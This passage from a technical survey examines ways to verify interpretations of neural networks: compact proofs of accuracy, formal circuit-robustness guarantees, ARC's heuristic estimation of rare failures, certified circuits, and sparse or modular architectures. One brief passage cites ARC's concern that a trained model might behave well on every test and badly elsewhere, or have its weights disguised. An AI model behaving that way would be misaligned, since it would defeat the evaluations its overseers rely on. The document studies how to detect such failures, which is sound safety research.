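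Researchers can look for backup heads without testing every set of heads. Gong and colleagues remove a known group of heads, then rank the others by how much more their removal matters than it did in the intact network. This takes 284 evaluations for the 141 other heads in GPT-2 small. The method ranked a documented backup above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact network. Gong and colleagues also prove that measurements of single heads in the intact network can be identical for a dormant backup and an irrelevant head.

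The method finds backups only for the group of heads that the researcher removes. Removing other groups of three heads did similar damage, but the method's ranking then no longer identified the documented backups. In eight other models, adding the heads it selected always improved an incomplete circuit more than adding random heads did. But in three of the eight, it did no better than adding the next heads known to have the same function. A prover would still have to consider every group to rule out hidden redundancy altogether.

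## What happens when an interpretation is turned into a proof?

Palumbo and colleagues tested an interpretation on sampled inputs and counted the failures. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses an interpretation to prove how often a network is right over all its inputs, without running it on each one.

### A sound bound from an explanation

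Gross and colleagues write a program, called a verifier, that reads the network's weights and computes a number *b*. They prove once, for all possible weights, that *b* never exceeds the network's true accuracy. Running the program on a particular network then completes the proof for that network. The record of this run makes up almost all of the proof, so they measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations. They measure its tightness by dividing *b* by the true accuracy.

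Two such programs need no interpretation. One always returns 0, which is a valid but uninformative lower bound for any network. The other runs the network on every input and returns the exact accuracy, which is feasible only for very small tasks. An interpretation can lead to a program that gives a useful bound with less computation, because it suggests which inputs the network handles alike and which parts of the network hardly matter. The verifier can then check one case for a whole group of inputs. For parts the interpretation leaves unexplained, it assumes the values that would lower accuracy most. Gross and colleagues call this "pessimal ablation", whereas patching experiments fill in averages or values from other inputs.

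A wrong interpretation therefore produces a low bound but never a false one. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, explicitly require that the verifier take the interpretation as an extra input and return a valid bound for any interpretation. CoVeNN's guessed intervals can likewise be wrong without making a result false. However, the proofs treat the network's arithmetic as exact, and Gross and colleagues leave rounding errors to later work.

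### A transformer that finds the largest number

The test case is a transformer that reads *K* numbers and outputs the largest. In the main experiment *K* is 4 and the numbers run from 0 to 63, so there are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to check them all. The network has one layer with a single attention head, a 32-dimensional residual stream, and no MLP or normalisation. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these networks from different random seeds, and the networks' average accuracy was 99.92%.

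The final stream at the last position is the embedding of the last number, *q*, plus whatever the head wrote. If we leave out the small effects of position, the network's score for the answer *w* is

$$\ell_w = u_w(q)+\sum_i a_i\,v_w(t_i),\qquad a_i=\frac{e^{s(q,t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(q,t_j)}}.$$

Here $s(q,t)$ is the attention score that the head gives to the number *t*, $v_w(t)$ is what attending to *t* adds to the score for *w*, and $u_w(q)$ is what the last number adds to that score without passing through the head. Each is a 64 by 64 table that the prover can compute from the weights.

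Gross and colleagues interpret the tables as follows:

- *Attention.* The head attends more to larger numbers, almost regardless of *q*. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4.
- *Copying.* The head raises the score of the number it attends to. This fails for numbers below about 7, but that matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about 0.01% of inputs.
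- *Direct path.* The last number's own contribution is small enough to ignore.

The attention table fits its description closely. A table has rank one if every entry is a number for its row times a number for its column. Any table can be written as a sum of rank-one tables whose sizes are given by its singular values. The attention table's largest singular value is about 620 times its second largest, so it is nearly rank one.

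### Shorter proofs, looser bounds

The brute-force proof uses none of this and takes about 2⁴⁷ operations. The first shortcut needs only the formula for the scores. Let *m* be the largest number in the input. The network prefers a wrong answer *w* if $\ell_w-\ell_m$ is positive. Multiplying this difference by the softmax denominator doesn't change its sign, and gives a sum with a separate term for each position:

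$$\sum_i e^{s(q,t_i)}\bigl[u_w(q)-u_m(q)+v_w(t_i)-v_m(t_i)\bigr].$$

If the input is (10, 3, 50, 7) and 10 has a larger term than 3, replacing the 3 with another 10 can only raise the sum. So if the network doesn't output *w* for (10, 10, 50, 7), it doesn't output *w* for (10, 3, 50, 7) either. If 3 has the larger term, we compare with (3, 3, 50, 7) instead. The verifier therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are only about 87,000 ways to choose them. The verifier assumes the least favourable order of the numbers, which makes the bound somewhat looser. This proof guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3% and takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force. Gross and colleagues call it cubic because the number of operations grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens.

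To run in less than cubic time, the verifier can consider only two of the three numbers at a time. It groups all numbers at least a certain gap below the largest and assumes the worst that any of them could contribute. If the interpretation is right, this weakens the bound only slightly, because the head hardly attends to numbers much smaller than the largest. The verifier counts any input with another number inside the gap as one the model gets wrong.

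Looking at two numbers at a time also loses cancellations, as intervals do at a residual addition. For example, let *f*(*x*, *y*) be *k*(*y*), which runs from 0 to 10, plus a deviation of at most 0.1 that depends on *x* and averages to zero. Let *g*(*y*, *z*) be −*k*(*y*). The sum is never below −0.1, but adding the separate minima, −0.1 and −10, gives a bound of −10.1. If we first move the average of *f* over *x* into the second term, that term becomes *k*(*y*) − *k*(*y*) = 0 and the bound is −0.1. Rewriting the sum this way raises the guaranteed accuracy of the subcubic proof from 34.9% to 70.2%.

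Gross and colleagues built 102 proof strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 variants of the subcubic one. The table gives the average bounds for some of these strategies over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Subcubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| Subcubic, low-rank attention table | 67.5% | 2²² |
| Subcubic, low-rank attention table and direct path | 61.0% | 2²¹ |
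| As above, with the cheapest bound on the attention residue | 28.3% | 2²¹ |

The strategies in the last three rows need at least as much work as the plain subcubic proof at this size, but their work on the simplified parts grows more slowly with the number of tokens. None of the strategies reduces the work on the copying table. Gross and colleagues think this is partly because they don't understand how the head copies 64 different numbers through 32 dimensions.

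Proof strategies that use more of the interpretation give looser bounds because they leave out more of the network. But among proofs of the same kind, the bound was tighter for networks whose attention table was closer to rank one. So the bound measures how well the interpretation fits, as long as we compare proofs of similar length.

The cubic proof also works for longer inputs, where brute force is infeasible: *K* = 20 would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations. On another 604 networks, the proof guaranteed average accuracies of 94.1% for *K* = 5, 91.4% for *K* = 10 and 88.4% for *K* = 20, each in under two minutes.

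### Small residues with a large product

The attention table is a product of four matrices: the embedding of the last number, the query matrix, the key matrix and the embedding of the number attended to. The shortest proofs avoid multiplying them out, which takes a lot of computation. They split each matrix into one or two rank-one pieces, which carry the interpreted behaviour, and a residue. The product of the four sums expands into 36 terms. In 35 of them at least one factor has rank one, so computing them exactly takes little work. The last term is the product of the four residues, and the verifier has to bound it.

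This term can change the head's preference between two numbers by at most the largest difference between two entries in the same row. The table gives several bounds on this difference for one network. Increasing a number by 1 raises the attention score by about 7 on this scale, so the last column, which is not in the paper, converts each bound into the equivalent increase in the number.

| How the verifier treats the four residues | Largest difference | Steps |
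|---|---|---|
| Multiplies them out (exact) | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiplies out part of the chain | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Multiplies the largest factors by which each can stretch a vector | 43 | 6 |
| Bounds row differences one matrix at a time | 97 | 14 |
| Multiplies their Frobenius norms | 2,732 | 390 |

The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. With the bound of 97, the proof can show that the head prefers the larger of two numbers only if they differ by at least about 14. With the bound of 2,732, it can't show this for any pair, because no two numbers differ by more than 63. The residues actually almost never affect the preference.

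The bounds that take little compute are so loose because they are calculated for the worst possible alignment of the residues. If one matrix stretches some vector by a factor of 4 and the next does the same, their product could stretch a vector by 16. But if the first matrix only produces vectors that the second maps to zero, the product is zero. Checking how the residues line up means multiplying the matrices, as with an exact frame condition. A human-readable pattern in the residues might replace the multiplication, but Gross and colleagues found none, and the residues look like random noise.

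Gross and colleagues call this compounding of structureless errors a key challenge for their approach. In their network, it happens among four matrices within one attention head. They speculate that across layers, too, there is in many cases no short explanation for why such errors don't build up, and cite the random networks of Hänni and colleagues as an example. If so, a proof about a deep network would have to either compute how the residues interact or assume the worst case at every module.

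One possible remedy is to fine-tune the network to suppress this noise. In AXRP's *40* (2025), a podcast interview, Gross said he was advising projects that do this in the hope of making networks provable. The resulting guarantee would apply only to the modified network.

### Groups and modular addition

The first follow-up studies added MLP neurons. Wu and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and no attention to combine two elements of a group. Their main example is the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network receives two rearrangements, *x* and *y*, and must output their combination, written *xy*. Two earlier teams had studied the same networks and given different explanations.

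Wu and colleagues found that the score for an answer *z* depends, approximately, only on the combination $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$, where $x^{-1}$ undoes *x*. For the correct answer *z* = *xy*, this combination is always the rearrangement that leaves everything in place. In a network with exactly this symmetry, the correct answer's score would exceed the best wrong answer's by the same margin for all 14,400 pairs of inputs, so the verifier would need to compute that margin only once.

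The verifier uses this in three steps:

1. It builds an idealised network from the interpretation.
2. It computes a lower bound on the idealised network's margin.
3. It computes an upper bound on the difference between the scores of the real and the idealised network.

If no score differs by more than *δ* between the real and idealised networks, a margin above 2*δ* in the idealised network proves that the real network's answer is correct. The interpretation is used only to define the idealised network, and step 3 accounts for all of the interpretation's errors.

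This verifier ran three times faster than brute force and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the trained networks. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful bound from either of the earlier explanations, and they take this as evidence that their own is more complete. The bounds they proved support that claim more strongly than this failure does, because a better verifier might still get a useful bound from the older explanations. Similarly, the networks without a good bound may work differently from the interpretation, or the bounding may have been too loose.

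*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) applies the approach to networks that add two numbers and keep the remainder. Earlier work had described what such a network's MLP computes, but not how. According to Wu and colleagues, the ReLU neurons together perform numerical integration. Their sum approximates an integral, much as thin rectangles approximate the area under a curve. This makes it possible to bound the network's error in linear time. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists work by Jaburi and colleagues (2025) as another use of compact proofs, and recommends the method for evaluating mechanistic explanations from any source. The proofs described here cover only single-layer networks trained on small mathematical tasks, and don't test how residues build up from one layer of a residual stream to the next.

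### Estimating instead of bounding

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) supported the work of Gross and colleagues and considers it a useful starting point, but believes that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. It instead studies heuristic estimates, which treat two quantities as independent unless someone has an argument that they are related.

We can try this on the four residues, in a calculation that is not in the paper. If the entries of the matrices are independent and average to zero, then the squared Frobenius norm of a product of two matrices is, on average, the product of their squared norms divided by the dimension they share. The four residues share a dimension of 32 at three places, and their norms multiply to 1,932, so the norm of their product should be about

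$$\frac{1932}{32^{3/2}}\approx 10.7.$$

The true value is about 12. We can also estimate the largest difference within a row by treating the entries of the product as independent draws from a normal distribution. This gives about 1, while the true value is 1.85. The estimate is far closer than the bound of 2,732, but it is too low, so a proof that relied on it would be unsound.

ARC's latest overview of its research (2026), written by one of its researchers as a personal view, uses an example from number theory. A number has the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose that, to estimate the average value of all numbers up to 2³⁰, we check 1,000 of them at random and find 520 with +1 and 480 with −1. Sampling would estimate the average at 40/1,000, or 0.04, on the assumption that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones. ARC's estimator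 starts from the presumption that the values average to zero and are unrelated to each other. The checked numbers then give no information about the rest, so the estimate is 40/2³⁰, or practically zero.

ARC wants to avoid the sampler's assumption because a trained model might behave well on every test and badly elsewhere. Its researchers hope to infer from the weights how often rare failures occur, even if no sample has shown one. The overview also warns against analysing a model one neuron at a time, since components that are each harmless can interact to produce harmful behaviour. The pieces of an analysis have to be simple and unable to combine to produce a bad outcome.

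*Competing with sampling* (2025) explains that ARC narrowed its goal that year to outperforming random sampling. ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any architecture and required precision, some estimator that works from the weights should do at least as well as sampling, on average over networks with random weights. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's research, reports that methods using a network's internals beat naive sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs.

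ARC now has an estimator for the average output of an MLP with random weights and normally distributed inputs. It reaches the same precision as sampling, averaged over the choice of weights, with less computation. It works through the network layer by layer and passes on cumulants, which are numbers that describe a distribution, such as its mean and variance. The statement between layers therefore summarizes how the activations are distributed, whereas the sequential rule would use a set that contains them all. ARC has also launched a public contest to improve its estimators for random MLPs.

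Trained networks are harder, because training creates relationships that a presumption of independence misses. ARC's researchers believe that every such relationship has a structural reason, which one could give to the estimator as advice. But they concede in their overview that they don't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind, and that an estimator whose presumptions are false can perform terribly. They also note that somebody could disguise a network's weights so thoroughly that studying them would reveal nothing beyond the network's inputs and outputs, so ARC plans to watch for structure while training creates it.

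A heuristic estimate is not sound. It can be too high or too low, and a new argument can change it, whereas the verifier's bound holds for the particular network even if the interpretation is wrong. The estimate also lacks the stated confidence level of a Clopper-Pearson interval. Even if the matching sampling principle is true, it only covers the average over random weights, so a single trained network may be an exception.

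Suppose that in the password example one text in 1,000 contains a password, and the unrelated module writes −0.7 along *u* in one text in 1,000. If we assume the two are independent, we would estimate that both happen in one text in a million. But if the module writes −0.7 exactly when a password is present, the MLP's assumption can fail on every text that contains one, which is 1,000 times as often as we estimated.

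## Can a circuit be guaranteed whatever the rest of the network does?

If a contract covers every combination of values the rest of the network can produce, it doesn't matter whether the unrelated module's writes are independent of the password. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) proves contracts close to this for circuits in small image networks. Its proofs cover the activations from every input in a continuous region, while sampled interchange tests insert activations from a list of other inputs.

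### Two guarantees

Let *f*(*z*) be the network's output on input *z*, and let *C* be a circuit. Write $f_C(z\mid\alpha)$ for the output when the modules in *C* compute as usual on *z* while we hold everything outside *C* at the values *α*.

A circuit is input-robust on a region *Z* if, for one fixed choice of *α* and a tolerance *δ*,

$$\lVert f_C(z\mid\alpha)-f(z)\rVert\le\delta\qquad\text{for every } z\in Z.$$

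In the experiments, *α* is zero everywhere, so the circuit has to match the network without any help from the other modules.

For the other guarantee, let *H*(*Z*) contain every joint setting of the activations outside *C* that the network produces on some input in *Z*. A circuit is patching-robust at a reference input *x* if

$$\lVert f_C(x\mid\alpha)-f(x)\rVert\le\delta\qquad\text{for every } \alpha\in H(Z).$$

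Here the circuit's own input stays fixed at *x*, and only the rest of the network varies.

Suppose the output is a sum *c*(*z*) + *r*(*z*), where the circuit contributes *c* and the rest of the network contributes *r*. Input robustness then requires that *r*(*z*) never exceed *δ* in size, while patching robustness requires only that *r*(*z*) stay within *δ* of *r*(*x*). If the rest of the network always contributes 100, the circuit is patching-robust but not input-robust.

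A patching-robust circuit does not have to contain the modules that produce the behaviour. If *Z* contains only the input *x*, patching changes nothing, so even a circuit with no modules passes. The guarantee is informative only if *Z* is large enough for patching to change values in the rest of the network.

Hadad and colleagues also combine the two, requiring agreement for every *z* in one region and every *α* that the network can reach from another region.

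### Checking the circuit and the network side by side

A standard verifier checks one network at a time. To compare a circuit with the network it came from, Hadad and colleagues build a larger network that contains both:

1. For input robustness, they place a second copy of the network next to the original. Both copies read the same *z*, and in the second copy every activation outside the circuit has its fixed value. The verifier bounds the difference between the two outputs.
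2. For patching robustness, the original reads any *z* in *Z*, and the second copy reads *x*. Extra connections carry the activations outside the circuit from the original into the second copy. The verifier compares the second copy's output with *f*(*x*), which is a known number.
3. For the combined guarantee, they use three copies. One supplies the patched activations, one computes the network's true output, and one runs the circuit.

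Because both copies are inside one network, the verifier can account for their shared input. Suppose the network's output runs from 3 to 9 over the region and the circuit's output is always 0.5 higher. Separate bounds on the two outputs would allow a difference of up to 6.5, whereas a verifier that tracks how both outputs depend on *z* can recover the actual difference of 0.5. However, the combined network is two or three times as large as the original.

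### The guarantee as a contract

We can read patching robustness as a contract for the circuit. The assumption is that the activations outside the circuit jointly lie in *H*(*Z*), and the guarantee is an output within *δ* of *f*(*x*).

This contract allows us to replace modules outside *C*. The argument follows directly from the definition and is not a published theorem. Suppose we replace any of these modules and run the new network on *x*, and let *β* be the joint activations outside *C* in that run. The modules in *C* are unchanged, so the new network's output is exactly $f_C(x\mid\beta)$. If *β* lies in *H*(*Z*), the guarantee puts this output within *δ* of the original output.

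We can replace several modules at once without adding up tolerances, because the contract always compares the result with the original network. But *β* must include any changes the replacement causes in later modules outside the circuit. To cover inputs other than *x*, we need the combined guarantee.

Checking that *β* lies in *H*(*Z*) means finding an input in *Z* on which the original network produces exactly the activations *β*. If there are more activations outside the circuit than numbers in the input, *H*(*Z*) is a thin surface in a larger space, and a tiny change to one module can move *β* out of it. A practical contract would have to cover a larger set that is easier to describe.

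### Why each module's range is not enough

Checking only that each new module stays within its predecessor's range is not enough. In a variant of the password example, the circuit consists of the head, which writes at least 1 along *u*, and the MLP, which needs to read at least 0.5. Outside the circuit, module *A* writes −*t* along *u*, where *t* depends on the text and lies between 0 and 0.7. Module *B* writes +*t*, so the two always cancel, and the circuit works for every pair of values they can jointly produce.

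If we replace *B* with a module that writes 0.7 − *t*, the range is still 0 to 0.7, so checking the new module separately finds no problem. But when *t* is 0.7, *A* writes −0.7 and the new module writes 0. The MLP may then read only 0.3, and the network reveals the password. Both values are in range, but the original network never produced them together.

Checking each module separately is sufficient if the circuit's guarantee holds for every combination of one permitted value per module. In this example, it fails for the combination of −0.7 and 0. If *A* never wrote less than −0.4, the worst combination would leave 0.6, and the guarantee would hold. Anyone could then replace *B* after checking only the new module's range. That check must cover everything the new module can read in the modified network.

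Hadad and colleagues call a set of activations closed under concatenation if values from separate runs can always occur together in one run. The reachable set then equals the product of the ranges. This almost never happens in a network with several layers. The first layer determines the second, so the values of all first-layer neurons on one input can occur with a second-layer neuron's value on another input only if that neuron has the same value on both. Closure would therefore force every second-layer neuron to be constant over the region. For a deep network, a guarantee over the product is almost always stronger than one over the reachable set, and the prover has to prove it separately.

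### Necessary alone, removable as a pair

Researchers usually want the smallest circuit that still agrees with the network, and they often look for it by removing one module at a time. Hadad and colleagues show what can go wrong with a toy network that has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. It has six components:

$$v_1=x_2,\quad v_2=v_3=x_1,\quad v_4=v_5=x_1\oplus x_2,\quad v_6=x_2\oplus x_2=0.$$

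The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, and the network's output is the XOR of all six components. Since two equal values cancel, the output is always $x_2$.

The circuit $\{v_1,v_2,v_3\}$ also outputs $x_2$. If we remove only $v_2$ or only $v_3$, the output becomes $x_2\oplus x_1$, which is wrong for some inputs. If we remove only $v_1$, the output becomes 0. So we can't remove any single component, but we can remove $v_2$ and $v_3$ together, because $v_1$ alone outputs $x_2$.

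Hadad and colleagues distinguish four notions of minimality, from weakest to strongest. In the table, a circuit is correct if it gives the same output as the network for every input.

| Notion | Requirement for a correct circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component whose removal makes it wrong | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component makes it wrong | $\{v_1,v_2,v_3\}$ |
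| Subset-minimal | Removing any set of components makes it wrong | $\{v_2,v_4\}$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No correct circuit has fewer components | $\{v_1\}$ |

The circuit $\{v_1,\dots,v_5\}$ is locally minimal, because removing any one of the five changes the output, although the paper gives it as an example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal.

The same thing can happen when modules add their outputs. In a network that computes ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x*) + *x* for *x* between 0 and 1, removing either ReLU changes the output, but removing both does not. Two modules that write opposite vectors to a residual stream behave this way. If two heads are redundant, however, we can remove either one but not both. Testing one module at a time can therefore make a module look necessary when it isn't, or unnecessary when it is.

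The problem disappears if correctness is monotonic, which means that adding components to a correct circuit never makes it incorrect. In that case, a single pass that tries to remove each component once ends with a subset-minimal circuit. If the result contained a smaller correct circuit, it would also contain some component outside that circuit. When the search tried to remove this component, the whole smaller circuit was still present, so by monotonicity what remained would have been correct, and the search would have removed the component. The XOR network is not monotonic, because adding $v_2$ to the correct circuit $\{v_1\}$ makes it incorrect.

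Hadad and colleagues state that their combined guarantee is monotonic if the patching region contains the input region and the reachable activations are closed under concatenation. Closure almost never holds exactly in a layered network, so this result doesn't show that the circuits in their experiments are subset-minimal.

Hadad and colleagues also search for the smallest possible circuit by collecting blocking sets, which are sets of components whose removal from the full network breaks the agreement. Under monotonicity, every correct circuit must contain at least one component from each blocking set, so the size of the smallest collection that does this is a lower bound on the circuit's size. For 50 images of digits, they tried blocking sets of up to three components, which took thousands of verifier calls per image. Some circuits from the ordinary search matched the lower bound. They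 excluded one run that returned an empty circuit. An empty circuit passes the combined test if the network's own output varies by less than the tolerance over the two regions.

### What the verifier certified

The experiments use four networks: a digit classifier (MNIST) with 34 neurons, and convolutional networks for recognizing traffic signs (GTSRB) and everyday objects (CIFAR-10) and for steering an aircraft along a taxiway (TaxiNet). The components in the convolutional networks are filters, each applying one small pattern detector across the image. Only the CIFAR-10 network has residual connections, and none of the four has attention.

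Both discovery methods start with the full network and go through its components from the last layer to the first, removing each one if the remaining network still passes a test. The sampling-based method tests agreement on three images, while the proof-based method runs the verifier on a region around each image. For the three classifiers, agreement means only that the correct class's score differs by at most *δ*. The table gives average results for input robustness.

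| Network | Components | Largest change per input value | *δ* | Size, sampled | Sampled circuits that are robust | Size, proved | Time, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 | 0.01 | 2 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 48 | 0.001 | 5 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 0.015 | 2 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 0.005 | 0.92 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

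The proof-based method removes a component only after the verifier has proved agreement, so all its circuits are guaranteed to be robust. Most sampled circuits lack this guarantee. The proof-based circuits have only a few more components, but finding them took thousands of times longer than sampling, which took less than half a second.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the sampling-based method, which used only the three unaltered images. Also testing random or deliberately harmful changes to them would probably have produced more robust circuits, though still without a proof of robustness.

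For patching robustness, Hadad and colleagues compared the proof-based method with two common methods that set the activations outside the circuit either to zero or to their average over training images.

| Network | Largest change per input value | *δ* | Robust, zero | Robust, average | Size: zero, average, proved | Time, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01 | 0.5 | 58.0% | 55.7% | 20.0, 19.2, 17.0 | 715 s |
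| GTSRB | 0.005 | 2 | 38.0% | 40.5% | 32.6, 33.4, 34.3 | 2,907 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 65.1, 64.1, 65.6 | 5,409 s |
| TaxiNet | 0.01 | 0.92 | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.8, 5.4, 5.4 | 176 s |

These percentages leave out circuits for which the verifier ran out of time. Timeouts made up at most 5% of cases for input robustness, but 12% for patching on MNIST and 31% for patching on CIFAR-10, so the true CIFAR-10 rates could be quite different.

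On CIFAR-10, the patching-robust circuits contain about 91% of the filters, so the guarantee gives hardly any freedom to replace modules outside the circuit. A looser tolerance might allow smaller circuits.

On MNIST, the proved circuits are smaller than the ones from zero patching, because small changes to an image move the other activations much less than setting them to zero does. Circuit size depends strongly on how much the image can change. The average circuit has 11.3 neurons if each input value can change by 0.005, and 23.2 if it can change by 0.05. For input robustness, the average rises to 28.8 of the 34 neurons at 0.05, while none of the sampled circuits is robust. Each proof covers only inputs near a particular image, so it doesn't cover what the rest of the network might do on an unrelated image.

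### A stable circuit need not be a correct one

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) proves a different kind of guarantee. Changing a few examples in the dataset can lead a discovery algorithm to a different circuit. The paper's method certifies which components stay in or out of the circuit when up to *r* examples are added, removed or replaced.

The method works with any discovery algorithm. It deletes each example with probability *p*, runs the algorithm on the remaining examples, and repeats this 1,000 times. It certifies a component as part of the circuit if the algorithm selects it with probability above a threshold *τ*, and as outside the circuit if the algorithm leaves it out with probability above *τ*. Otherwise, the method abstains and leaves the component out of the circuit.

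To see where *r* comes from, suppose somebody replaces *r* examples. With probability $p^r$, the random deletion removes all of them, and what remains is the same as it would have been without the edits. The edits can therefore lower a component's selection probability by at most $1-p^r$. A component that starts above *τ* stays above one half as long as

$$\tau-(1-p^r)\ge\tfrac12,\qquad\text{or}\qquad r\le\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}.$$

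For *p* = 0.6 and *τ* = 0.95, the values Anani and colleagues use for most of their image experiments, this allows one edit. That edit could lower the selection probability to as little as 0.55. The component would still win a majority vote, but it might no longer reach the threshold of 0.95. Anani and colleagues state that the certified circuit stays unchanged, but they prove only that the majority vote does.

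For GPT-2 small, the reported stability under as many as 59 edits to a set of 100 prompts requires a deletion rate of 99%. At that rate, a draw keeps one prompt on average, and about 37% of draws keep none. To pass a threshold of 0.95, a component must also be selected in most of these empty draws, so the certificate depends on what the algorithm returns when it has no data.

None of this proves that the circuit agrees with the network. An algorithm that ignored its data and always returned the same arbitrary circuit would be perfectly stable and get the highest certificate.

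Anani and colleagues separately measure how well the circuits work, and the certified ones do better than ordinary ones. In ResNet-101, an image classifier, they find a circuit for each of 100 classes. With everything else set to zero, the certified circuits recognise 95% of the images of their own class using 34% of the channels, while the ordinary circuits recognise 83% using 70%. But the full network recognises only 78%, so the certified circuits often give a different answer from the network they are supposed to explain. On a set of photographs chosen to fool classifiers, the full network is right 7% of the time and the circuits 94%, so they disagree on at least 87% of the images. The score counts only images of the circuit's own class, so a circuit that always answered with that class would get 100%.

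The method takes far less computation than verification. It stores each image's scores and reuses them for all 1,000 subsets, so it certifies a ResNet-101 circuit in 2.4 seconds, compared with 1.0 second for a single ordinary run.

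## Can networks be trained with modules that keep to an interface?

Hadad and colleagues verified circuits from networks trained without regard to modules, and some of those circuits contained most of the network. A designer can instead restrict which values modules exchange, through the architecture or through training. Some parts of a contract then hold by design, but the network is less capable or needs more compute.

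### A block of the stream for every variable

In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Friedman, Wettig and Chen divide the residual stream into separate blocks of coordinates, each holding one named variable. Each module reads only the variables selected for it during training and writes its result to its own block. A typical variable takes one of a fixed number of values, stored as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The trained network can be rewritten as an ordinary program because each module is a function of a few named variables.

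Most of the non-interference obligations follow from this layout. No module can change another's result, because the blocks don't overlap. A module's input can change only through the modules that write the variables it reads, and the list of selected variables shows every such path, including indirect ones. In the password example, the unrelated module could not write −0.7 along *u*, because *u* would lie in the head's block. This argument holds only if no normalisation runs across the whole stream. The prover still has to show that the head sets its variable correctly, because training determines what the head computes.

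With this layout, giving each of 1,056 modules a variable with 100 values would take 105,600 dimensions, about 26 times as many as a 4,096-dimensional stream has.

### Programs that a checker can prove

Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, work with a small programming language called C-RASP, which theorists use to describe what transformers can compute. A C-RASP program is a list of rules, each defining one variable at every position of a text. Some rules are true or false, and others count the positions so far at which a condition holds. This program accepts strings of correctly nested brackets:

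1. Count the opening brackets so far.
2. Count the closing brackets so far.
3. Mark a violation wherever the second count exceeds the first.
4. Accept if there has been no violation and the two counts are equal.

The string "())(" ends with equal counts, but the program rejects it because of the violation at the third bracket. Each rule reads only the rules it names, and no other rule can change its result, so these programs have the same clean interfaces as Friedman and colleagues' modules.

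Jiang and colleagues prove properties of such programs by translating them into Lustre, a language for embedded control software that already has strong model checkers. A checker can prove, for strings of every length, that two programs accept the same strings or that one accepts only strings the other accepts. If the property is false, the checker can return a string that violates it. No checker can settle every case, because the general problem is undecidable.

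They find the programs by simulated annealing, which makes small random changes to a program, keeps every improvement, and sometimes keeps a worse version to avoid getting stuck. Each counterexample the checker finds becomes a new example for the search. The team tested the method on 18 simple languages with a limit of 300 seconds. For 15 of them, it found a program provably equivalent to a given one. For 11, it found a program that fitted labelled examples and provably stayed within a partial specification. The longest program they print has 20 rules.

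These proofs establish the intended property only if the specification is correct. Jiang and colleagues describe one language as the strings with at least as many *a*'s as *b*'s, but the program they print for it accepts strings with at most as many *a*'s as *b*'s. Another program is meant to accept strings that contain an *a*, but the printed version checks for a *b*. These may be printing errors, but an equivalence proof against either program would still succeed and would prove the wrong property.

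None of the programs came from a trained transformer. Jiang and colleagues say they know of no way to restrict a transformer's training so that a C-RASP program can be extracted from it. C-RASP also can't express parity (whether a string contains an even number of *a*'s), and the best program the search found for parity got only 83% of the training examples right. A proof about a program becomes a proof about a network only if somebody builds the program into the network and deals with any paths that bypass it.

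### Few connections instead of none

A network can keep a shared stream if each module uses only a small part of it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained such models on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They also limited activations, leaving about one in four nonzero.

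Sparse weights would make interference between neurons rare. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a neuron in a stream of 4,096 coordinates, or channels, reads about four channels and writes to about four. If those channels were random, the first neuron would write to a channel that the second reads in only about 0.4% of ordered pairs. The other pairs would satisfy the exact frame condition. Training doesn't place the weights at random, but a prover can read the actual connections off the matrices. Normalisation, if the model uses it, still connects all the channels.

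Gao and colleagues measured circuit size on 20 tasks where the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the circuit, the smallest part of the network that could still do the task with everything else fixed at its average value. When the models had the same training loss, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in the dense one. Removing a circuit while keeping the rest of the network severely damaged performance on that circuit's task.

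In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One early MLP neuron detects an opening quote, and a second is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the quote and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The circuit has nine connections, but its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a contract for the circuit has to limit what arrives through the other 32.

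The circuit that decides whether to close one list or two shows how an interpretation can reveal a missing assumption. A head averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text, and a later head compares the average with a threshold. Two opening brackets among 100 tokens give the same average as one among 50, so the average alone can't always distinguish a nested list from a flat one. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the full model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also made it fail. Dense models of similar ability failed on long lists too. A contract for this circuit would need to limit the text's length and exclude stray brackets.

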